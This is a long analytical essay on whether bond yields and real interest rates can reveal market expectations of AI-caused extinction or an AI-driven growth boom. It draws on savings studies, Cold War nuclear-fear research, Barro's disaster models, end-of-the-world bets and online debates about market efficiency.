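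Professional forecasters don't always expect slower growth to lower interest rates. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* describes a period when private forecasters cut their long-run growth forecasts but left their long-run forecasts of the real short-term rate unchanged. The paper raises the concern that the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve's policymakers, who did expect slower growth to lower rates, had overestimated the effect.

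### Shared trends and the demand for investment

Growth and real rates both fell for decades before the pandemic, so they would look related even if neither affected the other. In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith tried to account for a fall of 4.5 percentage points in real rates around the world. They include slower expected growth among the causes, mainly for the later years, but give more weight to shifts in saving and investment. Ageing populations and rising inequality increased saving, as did emerging economies building up reserves against a crisis. Machinery got cheaper and governments invested less, so borrowers needed less money. Christensen and Rudebusch give a similar list of causes.

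Using changes instead of levels removes much of this problem, since a slow trend contributes little to the difference between one survey and the next. But when a recession begins, forecasters often lower their growth forecasts in the same months that the central bank cuts interest rates, and those cuts lower 10-year yields somewhat. This would produce a positive β even if no household had thought about its future income.

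A further difficulty is that expected growth can also raise interest rates by leading companies to borrow more. Andrews and Farboodi describe this as a standard prediction, though they note that yields have moved the other way around AI releases. (The opposite is possible in theory too. When a project can't be undone and its prospects are uncertain, good news may lead firms to wait, which reduces borrowing.)

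Whether savers or companies raise the rate matters a great deal for inferring expectations of extinction, though it hardly matters for inferring whether investors expect a boom. A company has no reason to build more factories because everyone may die, so if the historical link between growth and rates works through investment, it is not evidence of how rates respond to mortal danger. That part of the argument needs evidence on saving.

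### People who expect to die sooner

The best evidence comes from studies of people who got new information about their life expectancy. Chow and colleagues collect several.

Two studies are from Malawi. A new AIDS therapy reached some areas before others, so Baranov and Kohler (2018) could compare people who gained access early with people who had to wait. Longer life expectancy led to more saving and more spending on education. In an experiment, Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock. The experiment is the cleaner test of the theory because the information changed people's beliefs without changing their health.

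Huntington's disease is inherited and reduces life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. College is a form of saving because a student gives up income now for higher earnings later, and a shorter career makes that exchange less worthwhile.

Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found in an American survey that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved a smaller share of their income. The difference remained after controls for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background, but a survey of this kind can't rule out that some other trait causes both the pessimism and the lower saving.

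These results support the idea that people who expect shorter lives save less. They may understate the effect of extinction, since someone who expects to die young may still save for their children.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not show how far interest rates would move. One Malawian farmer who saves by buying another goat does not change the rate at which others can borrow. Only a change in saving across a whole economy can move that rate, and few studies are done at that scale. The closest is Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009), on Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953. Years of education rose by 3% for each extra year of life expectancy, but the study measured schooling and has no data on interest rates.

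### Saving under the nuclear threat

The Cold War is the closest thing to a historical test of how extinction risk affects saving and interest rates, because whole populations feared the same catastrophe at the same time. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod cite Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989.

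Chow and colleagues have given two incompatible accounts of how fear of nuclear war affected saving. In their January 2023 essay, they wrote that people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. In their November 2023 paper, they cited most of the same research as evidence that these people saved more. The abstracts of the original studies support the essay.

The economist Joel Slemrod did most of the research on how the nuclear threat affects saving. His *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) reported a large and statistically significant effect on private saving in the US, though he did not regard his tests as conclusive. The published version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), argues that a greater threat reduces saving because people expect a shorter future and so are less willing to postpone consumption. Slemrod tested this by adding a measure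 of the perceived threat to a standard equation for the saving rate. According to Chow and colleagues, his measures included opinion polls and the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe.

*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (Slemrod, 1990) compared 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. Other things equal, private saving was lower in countries where more people expected a world war. A 10 percent increase in the share of the population that thought war likely was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the saving rate.

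That estimate is too large to be a believable causal effect. If "10 percent" means ten percentage points, the easing of American fears between 1983 and 1989 should have raised the US saving rate by about nine points, but no such rise occurred. The sample has only 19 countries, so some other difference between countries where fear was high and those where it was low could easily explain much of the result.

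Evidence from individuals is more persuasive. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, which had 431 respondents by Chow and colleagues' count. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, and planned to save less in future relative to their current saving. The pattern held after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

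*Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett and colleagues, 1994) re-examined the history of US saving using a newly compiled series of opinion polls. Chow and colleagues also list this study among those that found more saving with more fear, but they report Slemrod's results backwards in the same passage, so their description of this study is unreliable.

People who feared nuclear war saved less, which suggests that they expected to die or expected their savings to be worthless afterwards. Fear of war could instead have led them to save more as a precaution, since many people might survive a nuclear war.

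Slemrod suggested in 1982 that the nuclear threat might also affect asset prices and the way interest rates vary with maturity. Four decades later, Chow and colleagues searched the literature and found essentially no research on real rates and existential risk.

In 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. If bond investors had also put it at 50%, and had expected money to be useless after such a war, the shortcut in the previous section implies that the 10-year real rate would have been about seven percentage points higher. Yet no real rate ever went above 5% in the essay's data, which begin with British bonds in 1985. British investors may have thought war much less likely than the American public had two years earlier, or they may have expected money to still have some use afterward.

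Share prices from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also suggest that investors were fairly calm. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) used daily prices from Canada, Mexico and the US, and concluded that investors saw very little risk that the crisis would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. But investors did not ignore the danger altogether. Finer (2021) found that shares fell further in American companies whose headquarters were more exposed to missiles in Cuba, according to intelligence assessments that were secret at the time.

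Finer's comparison can only detect fear of a war that some investors would survive. If everyone dies, shares in a company based in Miami and shares in one based in Seattle are both worthless. Andrews and Farboodi derive the general rule that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on the futures in which money is still worth something. So investors in 1962 could have become much more afraid of extinction without changing the relative price of the two companies' shares.

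## Can a price contain the chance of extinction if nothing pays out afterwards?

Comparing shares in Miami with shares in Seattle cannot reveal how much investors fear extinction, but the price of a bond can reflect that fear. Wealth is worthless once everyone is dead, so a bond that is useful only if humanity survives loses value as extinction becomes more likely. For the same reason, a contract that pays only if humanity dies out is worth nothing, however likely extinction is.

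### A worthless contract and a cheap bond

Both results follow from the stochastic discount factor M. An asset that pays Y units on a future date costs

V = E[M × Y]

today. That is the average, over all futures, of what the asset pays times what the payment is worth. In the standard model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the discount factor for a date h years ahead is

M = u′(Cₕ) / [(1 + ρ)^h × u′(C₀)]

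if humanity is still alive, and zero if it is not.

Suppose consumption never grows and nobody is impatient, so M is 1 in every future where humanity survives. The table shows the prices of two contracts that mature in ten years. One pays $100 only if humanity has died out by then, and the other is an ordinary bond that promises $100 whatever happens.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Price of the extinction contract | Price of the bond | Yearly yield on the bond |
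|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | 0% |
| 10% | $0 | $90 | 1.1% |
| 50% | $0 | $50 | 7.2% |
| 90% | $0 | $10 | 25.9% |

A contract that pays only if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing, even when extinction is nearly certain, because nobody would be left to spend the money. The price of an ordinary bond that pays $100 can still reflect the risk, because a buyer pays only for the futures in which she can use the $100. The more likely she thinks extinction is before the bond pays out, the less she offers for it today.

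Ordinary mortality works the same way. A woman with no heirs would pay nothing for life insurance however ill she was, but the sicker she was, the less she would pay for a pension that starts in ten years.

Finance textbooks usually assume that the discount factor M is never zero. If M were zero in some possible future, a claim that paid only in that future would be free, and traders should quickly bid up its price. Andrews and Farboodi relax this assumption and require only that M is never negative. The extinction contract is free, but traders have no reason to bid up its price because nobody would be alive to use the payout.

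This is also why a prediction market on extinction would fail. Such markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs, and people usually treat the price divided by that sum as the event's probability. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives the next ten years is worth the same as the bond in the table, since their payouts differ only in futures where humanity is extinct and $100 is useless. Dividing the contract's price by the bond's always gives a survival probability of 100%, whatever the traders believe.

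### Where the probability cancels out

The same problem affects any comparison between assets that pay on the same date. Take two of them, with payments Y and Y′. Each price is the chance that money still has value on that date, multiplied by the average of M times the payment in the futures where it does. That chance appears in both prices, so it drops out when one divides them:

V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

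The vertical bar means "counting only futures in which". Andrews and Farboodi use this identity as a test. If news changes the ratio between two such prices, a change in the probability of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

For example, on December 2, 2026, the ordinary 10-year Treasury bond yielded 5.07% and the inflation-linked one 2.91%. If each made a single payment at the end, the ordinary bond would cost about 81% as much as the inflation-linked one. If investors suddenly came to believe that the risk of extinction was 1% a year, both prices would fall by almost 10% and the yields would rise to about 6.1% and 3.9%, but the ordinary bond would still cost about 81% as much as the inflation-linked one.

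In *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, Barro (2005) tried to explain the *equity premium*, the extra return that investors get on shares compared with safe government debt. His model of asset prices includes both economic disasters and events that end the world, such as all-out nuclear war or an asteroid collision. In his baseline, a 1% yearly chance that output halves raises the premium from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points. A 1% yearly chance that the world ends raises the returns on shares and safe debt equally, so the premium doesn't change.

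A change in the ratio shows that investors have revised their view of the futures in which money still has value, for example by changing their inflation forecast. If the ratio does not change, the probability of extinction may still have risen or fallen. Andrews and Farboodi apply this test to ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries around the release of AI models.

It also requires both assets to pay on the same date. A share is a claim on decades of future dividends, so the prospect of extinction lowers its price relative to this year's earnings. In Barro's model, a 1% annual risk of extinction would cut the ratio of share prices to earnings from about 25 to about 20. That drop reflects a change in the price of later money in terms of present money, which an interest rate measures more directly.

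### Danger looks like impatience

For a bond that makes one payment in h years, the pricing formula gives a yield y of

1 + y = (1 + ρ)/(1 − δ) × (E[u′(Cₕ)/u′(C₀) | survival])^(−1/h)

when the extinction hazard δ is the same every year. The final factor covers growth and uncertainty in the futures where people survive. Time preference and extinction appear only in the fraction (1 + ρ)/(1 − δ), and no bond yield can separate them. In an economy without growth, a real rate of 3% could mean that people are impatient at 3% a year and feel perfectly safe. It could equally mean that their time preference is 1% and they expect a 2% chance of extinction every year.

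This matters for anyone who wants to infer a probability from the *level* of the real rate, because economists don't observe time preference directly. They often choose a value that makes their model fit the data, and that value would already include the effect of any constant extinction risk that investors perceived. Barro uses 2% in the working paper and 3% in the version he published a year later. The difference between these two routine choices is as large as the effect of a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade.

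Changes in the real rate are more informative, since a whole population is unlikely to become much less patient in a month. Differences between maturities may also help. Suppose investors see no risk of extinction for five years, a 5% yearly risk for the next five, and none after that. The five-year rate would not change, the 10-year rate would rise by about 2.6 percentage points, and the 20-year rate would rise by about 1.3. Ordinary impatience would not produce this hump, though expected growth could.

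Barro points out that a general collapse of property rights has the same effect on prices as the end of the world. An investor who expects to lose everything she owns in a revolution has as little reason to save as one who expects to die. A high real rate could therefore reflect fear of expropriation, even if investors were confident that everyone would survive.

The yield is the return that people earn if the world survives. In Barro's model, a higher extinction hazard raises the yield only enough to make up for the chance of getting nothing. The expected return, which also counts the futures in which nobody collects, therefore does not depend on the hazard.

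### Doom and unlimited abundance

Explosive growth creates a further ambiguity. *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper (2025), calls the two extremes "doom", which is extinction, and "bliss", which is growth so fast that everyone can consume as much as they like.

The model has a random date T. Until T, people get utility from consumption in the usual way. After T, they get some other level of utility that does not depend on how many assets they own. That level can be arbitrarily low or high without affecting the price of a bond, because bond prices depend on how much better off one more unit of wealth would make someone. After T, an extra unit adds nothing, whether people are dead or already have everything.

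The discount factor is therefore zero after T in both cases, and only the probability that T comes before the bond matures affects the price. An investor who expects paradise in 2035 and one who expects annihilation in 2035 would both pay nothing for a bond that matures in 2040. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that asset prices cannot be used to tell the two beliefs apart.

The conclusion holds exactly only if abundance is unlimited. Growth of 30% a year, the threshold for aligned transformative AI, makes people very rich, but they still have some use for money. With γ = 1 and no time preference, an extra unit of consumption is worth 77% as much after one year of the boom as it was before, and about 7% as much after ten years. Because so little of its value remains, the 30-year rate in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's calibration was only slightly higher when AI was certain to be misaligned than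 when it was certain to be aligned.

Because of that remaining 7%, a contract on explosive growth would have a price, but the price would be misleading. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a boom starts immediately and lasts ten years, and that nothing changes if it doesn't. A contract that pays $100 in ten years if the boom has happened is worth about $3.60 today. A bond that pays $100 in either case is worth about $53.60. Dividing the contract's price by the bond's gives about 7%, and someone who took that for the traders' forecast would underestimate the probability of the boom by a factor of seven.

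Still, 7% is more than the zero that the same method gives for extinction, so relative prices could in principle distinguish an expected ordinary boom from expected extinction. If investors expected a boom, assets that pay especially well in one would gain value relative to bonds, while a fear of extinction would not change the ratio. This signal weakens as the boom gets more extreme, because money would be worth less.

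Chow and colleagues describe two assumptions, either of which would mean that the prospect of extinction raises real interest rates but the prospect of a boom does not. A very high real rate would then be a sign of extinction risk rather than a coming boom. One assumption is that people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a boom that enriches everyone equally leaves an extra unit of consumption as valuable as before. The other is that the boom keeps bringing new goods worth buying, as in a 2023 model by the economist Philip Trammell.

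On the standard assumptions, the prospect of either extinction or AI-driven prosperity raises real interest rates, so a very high rate wouldn't show how much of each investors expect. A low rate seems to be evidence against both, unless investors also fear a catastrophe that people would survive, because that fear could keep the rate low.

### A disaster with survivors

When people expect to be poorer, they save more, and this lowers the real rate. Barro's formula for the safe rate contains this effect and the effect of extinction side by side. With p for the yearly chance of a disaster and b for the share of consumption it destroys, the formula is

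r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v − p × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

The first four terms are the Ramsey rule with its correction for ordinary uncertainty. The last term lowers the rate because a unit of consumption becomes (1 − b)^(−γ) times as valuable after the disaster.

Suppose γ = 3 and a disaster destroys 40% of consumption. An extra dollar is then 0.6^(−3), or about 4.6, times as useful to survivors as it was before, so a bond that still pays in full acts as a kind of insurance. A 1% yearly chance of this disaster lowers the safe rate by 1% × (4.6 − 1), or about 3.6 percentage points, whereas a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by about one point.

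The next table repeats the calculation for other losses. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, the published version of his paper, Barro (2006) counted 60 episodes in 35 countries in which output per person fell by 15% or more, excluding the demobilizations after the world wars. The largest losses were 64%, in Germany and Greece around the Second World War.

| Event with a 1% chance each year | Change in the safe rate, γ = 1 | Change in the safe rate, γ = 3 |
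|---|---|---|
| Loss of 15% of consumption | −0.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Loss of 40% | −0.7 points | −3.6 points |
| Loss of 64% | −1.8 points | −20.4 points |
| Extinction | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |

The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers the interest rate, and the worse the disaster, the more it does so, but the risk of extinction raises the rate. In the formula, a bond is extremely valuable in a ruined world with a few inhabitants and worthless in an empty one. This jump is a strange feature of the theory, because the two catastrophes might look nearly identical until the end.

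A government that has lost most of its economy will probably not pay its debts in full. Barro estimates that governments partially defaulted on their bills in 25 of his 60 disasters, usually through inflation. In the countries with data, bills earned an average real return of 7.5% a year during the Great Depression but lost 18% a year during the Second World War. If bondholders have a 40% chance of losing 40% of their money in the 40% disaster, the safe rate falls by 2.9 points instead of 3.6. If they were sure to lose everything, the disaster would raise the yield by one point, as extinction does.

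So the net effect on the real rate depends on which kind of catastrophe investors fear. Suppose they think AI might kill everyone or destroy 40% of consumption, with bonds still paying in full in the second case. With γ = 3, the real rate falls if the survivable disaster makes up more than about 22% of the combined probability. With γ = 1, the value in the 2023 essay, the share must exceed 60%. Barro uses 3 or 4, on the grounds that finance researchers usually put γ between about 2 and 5 and that a similar range fits countries' saving rates.

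The argument from low rates has a weakness, because investors could fear extinction a good deal and still accept a low real rate if they also feared a disaster that would leave them alive and poor. The argument is stronger against a forecast of near-certain extinction very soon, since that forecast leaves little probability for any other outcome.

Historical evidence is mixed on which effect is stronger. Barro observes that expected real interest rates in the United States were low during major wars, including the Second World War, and suggests that a higher chance of economic disaster explains this. Yet in Slemrod's studies, people who feared nuclear war saved less, which would push rates up. Perhaps Americans expected to survive a conventional war but not a nuclear one. A formula that can fit both findings is hard to refute, and it gives little guidance about AI unless we already know which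 outcomes worry investors.

### A bet in which the doubter pays first

Two people who disagree about whether humanity will go extinct by a certain date can bet on it if the doubter pays the pessimist at the start. The doubter has to pay first because the pessimist couldn't collect after an extinction. The pessimist can spend the money in the meantime, and repays a larger sum if humanity survives past the date.

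Bryan Caplan, an economist who finds the danger from AI fanciful, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk who considers the danger grave. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation (Caplan 2017).

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky is a loan whose repayment doubles the lender's purchasing power in just under 13 years, a real interest rate of 5.5% a year (2^(1/12.95) − 1). Caplan calculated the same rate and described the bet as mainly a wager that real rates would stay below 5.5%, since above that he could double his money without Yudkowsky's help. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

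The price-ratio identity explains why the bet reveals so little about extinction. An inflation-linked bond maturing in 2030 would have paid Caplan nothing in the same futures as the bet. If he was going to save the $100 anyway, and the bond yielded 2%, he would get $200 from the bet or about $129 from the bond if the world survives, and nothing from either if it does not. He should prefer the bet even if he thinks extinction is nearly certain, as long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay. By the same logic, a pessimist who can borrow elsewhere at 2% should turn down a loan at 5.5%, however soon he expects to die.

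The probability of extinction matters only to someone choosing between spending now and spending later. A borrower with no time preference, a steady income and no cheaper source of credit gains from these terms if he thinks the chance of extinction before 2030 is above 50%. That corresponds to a hazard of about 5% a year.

Two terms of the bet illustrate how M works. The bet covers only an end of the world caused by unaligned AI, but Caplan wrote that he would gladly have offered the same odds on extinction from any cause, since he could not collect in any case, so the restriction is worth nothing to him. He also wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth in 2030. He would therefore be owed $200 even after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, when the money might be unusually valuable and unusually hard to collect.

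We also can't infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from the interest rate he accepted. He said in the comments that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his. He wanted to exploit Caplan's winning streak by having him bet on the world's survival, and he warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about timing. Other commenters mentioned the risk that Yudkowsky would default or that both men would forget the bet.

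The terms have since become steeper. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world still exists on January 1, 2030. Doubling the money in less than four years implies a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. If Colburn has no time preference and no access to cheaper credit, he gains only if he expects at least a 16% chance each year that the world will end.

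Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks that anyone who took the danger seriously would. But most pessimists could take it seriously without borrowing massively. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction over the next decade faces a risk of about 1% a year. By the Ramsey rule, that raises the highest real rate at which they should want to borrow by roughly one percentage point, which is less than the gap between household and government borrowing rates.

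Caplan's challenge has more force against people who consider extinction within a few years more likely than not, but even they would struggle to borrow much on that basis. A pessimist gains nothing from a loan if he sets aside enough to repay it, and if he spends the money, he may have nothing left to repay it with in 2030. A sensible lender would charge extra for that risk, whatever he believed about extinction.

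## Would informed investors correct a rate that ignored the risk?

In theory, the price of a long bond falls when investors start to fear extinction. But if most investors have never thought about the risk, the price will change only when better-informed investors trade against them, and those investors need a chance to profit while money is still useful to them.

### Betting that rates will rise

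To *short* a bond, a trader borrows it, sells it, and later buys it back to return it to the lender. If yields rise in the meantime, the bond's price falls and she keeps the difference. She can profit before transformative AI arrives if other investors start to expect it.

Her gain, as a percentage of the bond's price, is roughly the duration multiplied by the rise in yield. Applied to a three-point rise in long-term rates, this rule gives the $1 trillion that Chow and colleagues see at stake in US Treasuries, which is the combined loss of all the bondholders. Short sellers could collect all of it only if they sold the whole market short without moving the price.

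For individuals, the essay suggests shorting a fund of long-term inflation-linked Treasuries with a duration of 20 years. By the rule, a three-point rise in yields would cut the fund's value by 60%. The rule overstates the effect of large moves, and a bond with a single payment in 20 years would lose about 44% if its yield rose from 1.6% to 4.6%. The essay also mentions a fund that bets against ordinary long Treasuries with triple leverage. With a duration of 18 years, the same rule gives a gain of 3 × 18 × 3 = 162%.

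Commenters on the essay, *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis), disagreed about whether a 162% gain was a lot. One pointed out that 162% over ten years is about 10% a year, roughly what ordinary share funds had earned, and that the triple-leveraged fund had lost about 85% in the previous decade. An even chance of gaining 162% or losing 80% over ten years has an average return of about 3.5% a year. Another commenter replied that the gain depends on how far rates move, so it could all come within a year. The trade is therefore excellent if other investors change their minds soon, but mediocre if they take a decade.

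A bet that AI will raise interest rates can also make money when rates rise for other reasons. The 30-year real rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 2.95% in September 2026, enough to cut the price of a single-payment bond due in 20 years by nearly a quarter. Anyone who shorted such bonds because of AI has probably made money, though inflation, war and government borrowing seem to explain the rise better than AI does.

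Chow and colleagues expect traders to find opportunities like this because traders have found more obscure ones. For example, traders worked out that the hydrogen bomb used lithium and which supplier was responsible for the Challenger disaster. In both cases, though, they could hope to be proved right fairly soon, because a company that supplied the bomb programme would report higher sales and investigators would look for the part that failed.

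The commenters also argued about Covid-19. US share prices began to crash on February 20, 2020, and one commenter recalled that her household was already discussing what to stock up on two weeks earlier. Another replied that February 21 was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. Even if the market was late, it was late by only a few weeks. But during the pandemic, investors also had new case counts every day, and those who bet on it could collect if they were right, which would be impossible after human extinction.

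### Spending the money instead

Someone who expects extinction can also gain even if no one else ever agrees with her. She can borrow at today's low rate, spend the money, and repay it only if she is still alive. This works even if AI kills everyone overnight, before any bond price has moved. Chow and colleagues recommend it to philanthropists in particular, who could borrow to pay for AI safety research now. They call it "impatient philanthropy", after Trammell's *patient* philanthropy. Trammell argues that donors who care equally about all generations should often invest their money and give it away later.

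The obstacle is getting credit. As one commenter pointed out, hardly anyone will make an unsecured loan with most of the repayment due in 15 years or more, because most people who wanted one would default. Some student loans come close. Mortgages are long and often cheap, but the value of the house limits their size. In *On AI and Interest Rates*, his January 2023 reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he locked in a 30-year mortgage at 2.5% in 2021 and had since made more from it than from all his other income. AI was only a minor reason for the decision.

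A reader asked Yudkowsky whether people should borrow to pay for AI safety. He answered that they should not until timelines were blatantly shorter and long-term loans were available, and then only if they had something useful to do with the money.

Shorting bonds does not get around the credit limit, because a short seller cannot spend the cash she receives for the borrowed bond. Her broker holds it as collateral and asks for more if the bond's price rises, and she gains only if the price falls. If she could spend the cash, she would have a long-term loan at the government's interest rate.

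People who already own bonds don't need to borrow, since they can sell the bonds and spend the proceeds. But many of the largest bondholders invest other people's money. If the managers of a pension fund ignored its obligations after 2045 because they thought the world would probably have ended by then, they might be breaking the law and would personally gain almost nothing. Banks hold government bonds partly because regulators require it.

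### The last holder of the bet

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that informed investors would not correct the rate even if they were certain that transformative AI was coming. He accepts, for the sake of argument, the essay's two outcomes, in which everyone ends up either dead or so rich that more money hardly matters.

He distinguishes two ways a price can change. Everyone may learn the same news and revise their valuation together, or a few people may know something others don't and bet until the price moves. The efficient market hypothesis is useful for forecasting mainly because of the second. So he asks whether a few well-informed investors would bet on higher interest rates.

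He imagines a machine that takes in a dollar and later pays out $100, plus fair compensation for the wait. Nobody knows when it will pay. A patient investor doesn't care when, so she would pay $99 for the machine today, and competition among patient investors would push the price up to $99. This is how markets normally incorporate knowledge of the future into today's prices.

Now suppose the machine pays out one day after transformative AI arrives. The argument then works backwards from the end, a method called *backward induction*.

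1. Whoever owns the machine on the last day before AI arrives will get $100 that is no use to her. The machine is worth nothing to her.
2. Someone who owns it the day before that can't use the money either, and cannot sell the machine to anyone who understands step 1.
3. The same is true of every earlier owner, back to today. Anyone who pays for the machine now is hoping to find a greater fool.

A bet on interest rates can pay earlier than this, because rates might rise before AI arrives. Jakob considers this objection and replies that rates will rise early only if a great many people reduce their saving early. The short seller is therefore betting that most consumers will realize AI is near long enough in advance for her to enjoy the profit. They must also conclude that they need their savings less. If they expect AI to take their jobs without making them rich, they will save more, and she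 will lose.

The machine models a bond well but a short position poorly. If AI arrives in 20 years, a 30-year bond pays out when money is useless, so by the same backward induction no informed investor should pay anything for it today. Chow and colleagues make this same claim. The bond keeps its price because uninformed investors are still willing to buy it. Informed investors should gladly sell to them, but once they have sold their own bonds, they have no reason to keep pushing the price down unless they expect the uninformed investors to recognize the risk too.

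### A poll of savers

Even if nobody bets, rates can rise because informed people save less. Jakob accepts this but thinks the effect would be tiny. He estimates that the world's balance sheets hold at least $500 trillion in assets and that yearly saving is between a quarter and a third of world output. World output was roughly $100 trillion in 2023, so that share is about $25 trillion to $33 trillion a year. A billionaire who spent an extra $1 billion on consumption would reduce yearly saving by less than 0.005%. To reduce it by 1%, ten million people would each have to spend about $25,000 to $33,000 more a year.

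Jakob concludes that interest rates would not respond until roughly tens of millions of people changed how much they save. He compares the rate to a poll of upper-middle-class consumers in the United States and Europe. If he is right, low rates show that these people are not planning for transformative AI, which is unsurprising, but they don't show what the best-informed investors think.

The comparison with a poll is imperfect because people influence the rate in proportion to the money they can move. A large fund that sells its bonds counts for far more than a household that takes a longer holiday. But if the fund uses the proceeds to buy shares or other bonds, world saving doesn't change. Relative asset prices may change, but the supply of savings stays the same until someone consumes more.

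### Is the money really useless?

Jakob's assumption that money becomes useless is right for extinction, but for a boom it conflicts with the essay's model. In that model, growth jumps to 30% a year, but people are no richer when the boom starts than they were the day before.

In a market that has ignored AI, a bond that repays a dollar in 20 years costs about 58 cents at the model's ordinary real rate of 2.8%. When the boom begins and investors recognize it, the rate jumps to 31% and the bond's price falls to less than half a cent. A short seller can immediately take a profit of almost 58 cents, while an extra dollar is still worth nearly as much to her as it was before the boom. A year later, an extra dollar is still worth 77% as much. The bet fails only if AI makes everyone rich almost overnight, or if the broker and the courts stop functioning.

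So traders have a reason to price in a boom even if they have none to price in extinction. How much this matters depends on which of the two is more likely. On the essay's baseline timeline, the shortcut formula gives a rise of 3.4 points in the 30-year rate. If bond prices reflected only the futures in which humanity survives, the rate would still rise by about 3 points with the essay's 15% chance that AI is misaligned, about 2 points with a 50% chance, and only about half a point with a 90% chance. Jakob's argument therefore barely weakens the essay's baseline case, but it makes a low rate nearly useless as evidence against the view that AI will almost certainly kill everyone.

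Caleb Maresca, whose model of competition for wealth appeared earlier, objected in the comments that people may want more money even after a boom. A trillionaire might still envy a quadrillionaire, or want political influence or a galaxy. If later profits have some value, backward induction supports the opposite conclusion. If consumers will cut their saving one day before AI arrives, traders should short bonds two days before, and other traders, knowing this, should short them three days before. Maresca compares this to a government promising to print a lot of money in a month, which makes prices start rising immediately.

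Jakob agrees that large enough profits would restore the chain but finds such profits implausible. He adds that the essay predicts high rates because people would stop saving if money were going to lose most of its value after AI arrives, but that same loss would give traders less reason to bet. This objection holds for money received long after the boom has begun, but not for a profit made at its start, when money is still valuable.

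Another commenter, Marcel D, asked whether a company or government with total control over the future would respect anyone's property. Investors who expect to lose their property rights have as little reason to hold AI shares as bonds.

The researcher Carl Shulman, also commenting on Jakob's post, rejects the idea that nobody can bet on short timelines, because he knows many investors who expect transformative AI soon and are betting on it. They mostly buy shares in AI companies, which offer better returns than a bet on interest rates, and they like cheap 30-year mortgages. They give weight to futures in which society is not completely overturned and property rights survive. Shulman thinks this may be justified, since governments that want to build advanced AI safely need computing power and talent, and so have reason to make credible promises to the people who provide them. Some investors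 also want money to give away during the transition.

Shulman mostly agrees with Jakob on interest rates. He calls them a bad and lagging indicator compared with AI shares, which are also a flawed forecast. He has a simpler explanation for low rates. From talking to investors and following their statements, he concludes that most of the money in AI shares, and overwhelmingly most of the money in the much larger bond market, belongs to people who don't confidently expect AI soon. Jakob replied that he agreed with all of this and had accepted the essay's two outcomes only to show that its conclusion did not follow from them. He added a note to his post to make that clear.

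Shulman's evidence is personal and dates from April 2023. Jakob had also talked to many investors in his former job at the consultancy McKinsey. But if they are right about what investors believe, Chow and colleagues were right about what the bond market expected. The remaining disagreement is over whether the market's expectation should change anyone else's mind.

### What it is worth to know the risk

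Some people doubt that even a well-informed saver would react to the threat of extinction. They argue that if the world ends, nothing she saved or spent will matter, so she should plan for the futures in which she survives, and in those she will want her savings.

The objection leaves out the years before the world might end, when a saver can still benefit from spending her money. Without any danger, a saver with $4 million to last 40 years, no interest, no time preference and γ = 1 would spend $100,000 a year. If she learns of a 50% chance that the world will end in ten years, her best plan is to spend $160,000 a year until then and $80,000 a year afterwards if she survives.

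Still, the gain is modest, worth on average about as much to her as an extra $5,600 a year on the old plan. The new plan also leaves her 20% poorer for 30 years if the world doesn't end, and someone who dislikes that prospect or doubts the forecast may reasonably do nothing. The Cold War studies suggest that people who feared nuclear war did save less, so the objection is probably too strong as a description of behavior, but it may explain why people would not react much.

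The gain is far smaller at lower probabilities. If the chance of extinction is 10%, she should spend about $108,000 a year for the first ten years and $97,000 afterwards, but this is worth only about $100 a year to her. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish discuss share prices in an appendix to the essay, and a commenter there made the same point about professional investors. The commenter argued that clients pay them to choose good investments, and that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that the client can decide whether to spend the money now. The commenter admitted to knowing little about the subject, but the calculation above supports the argument.

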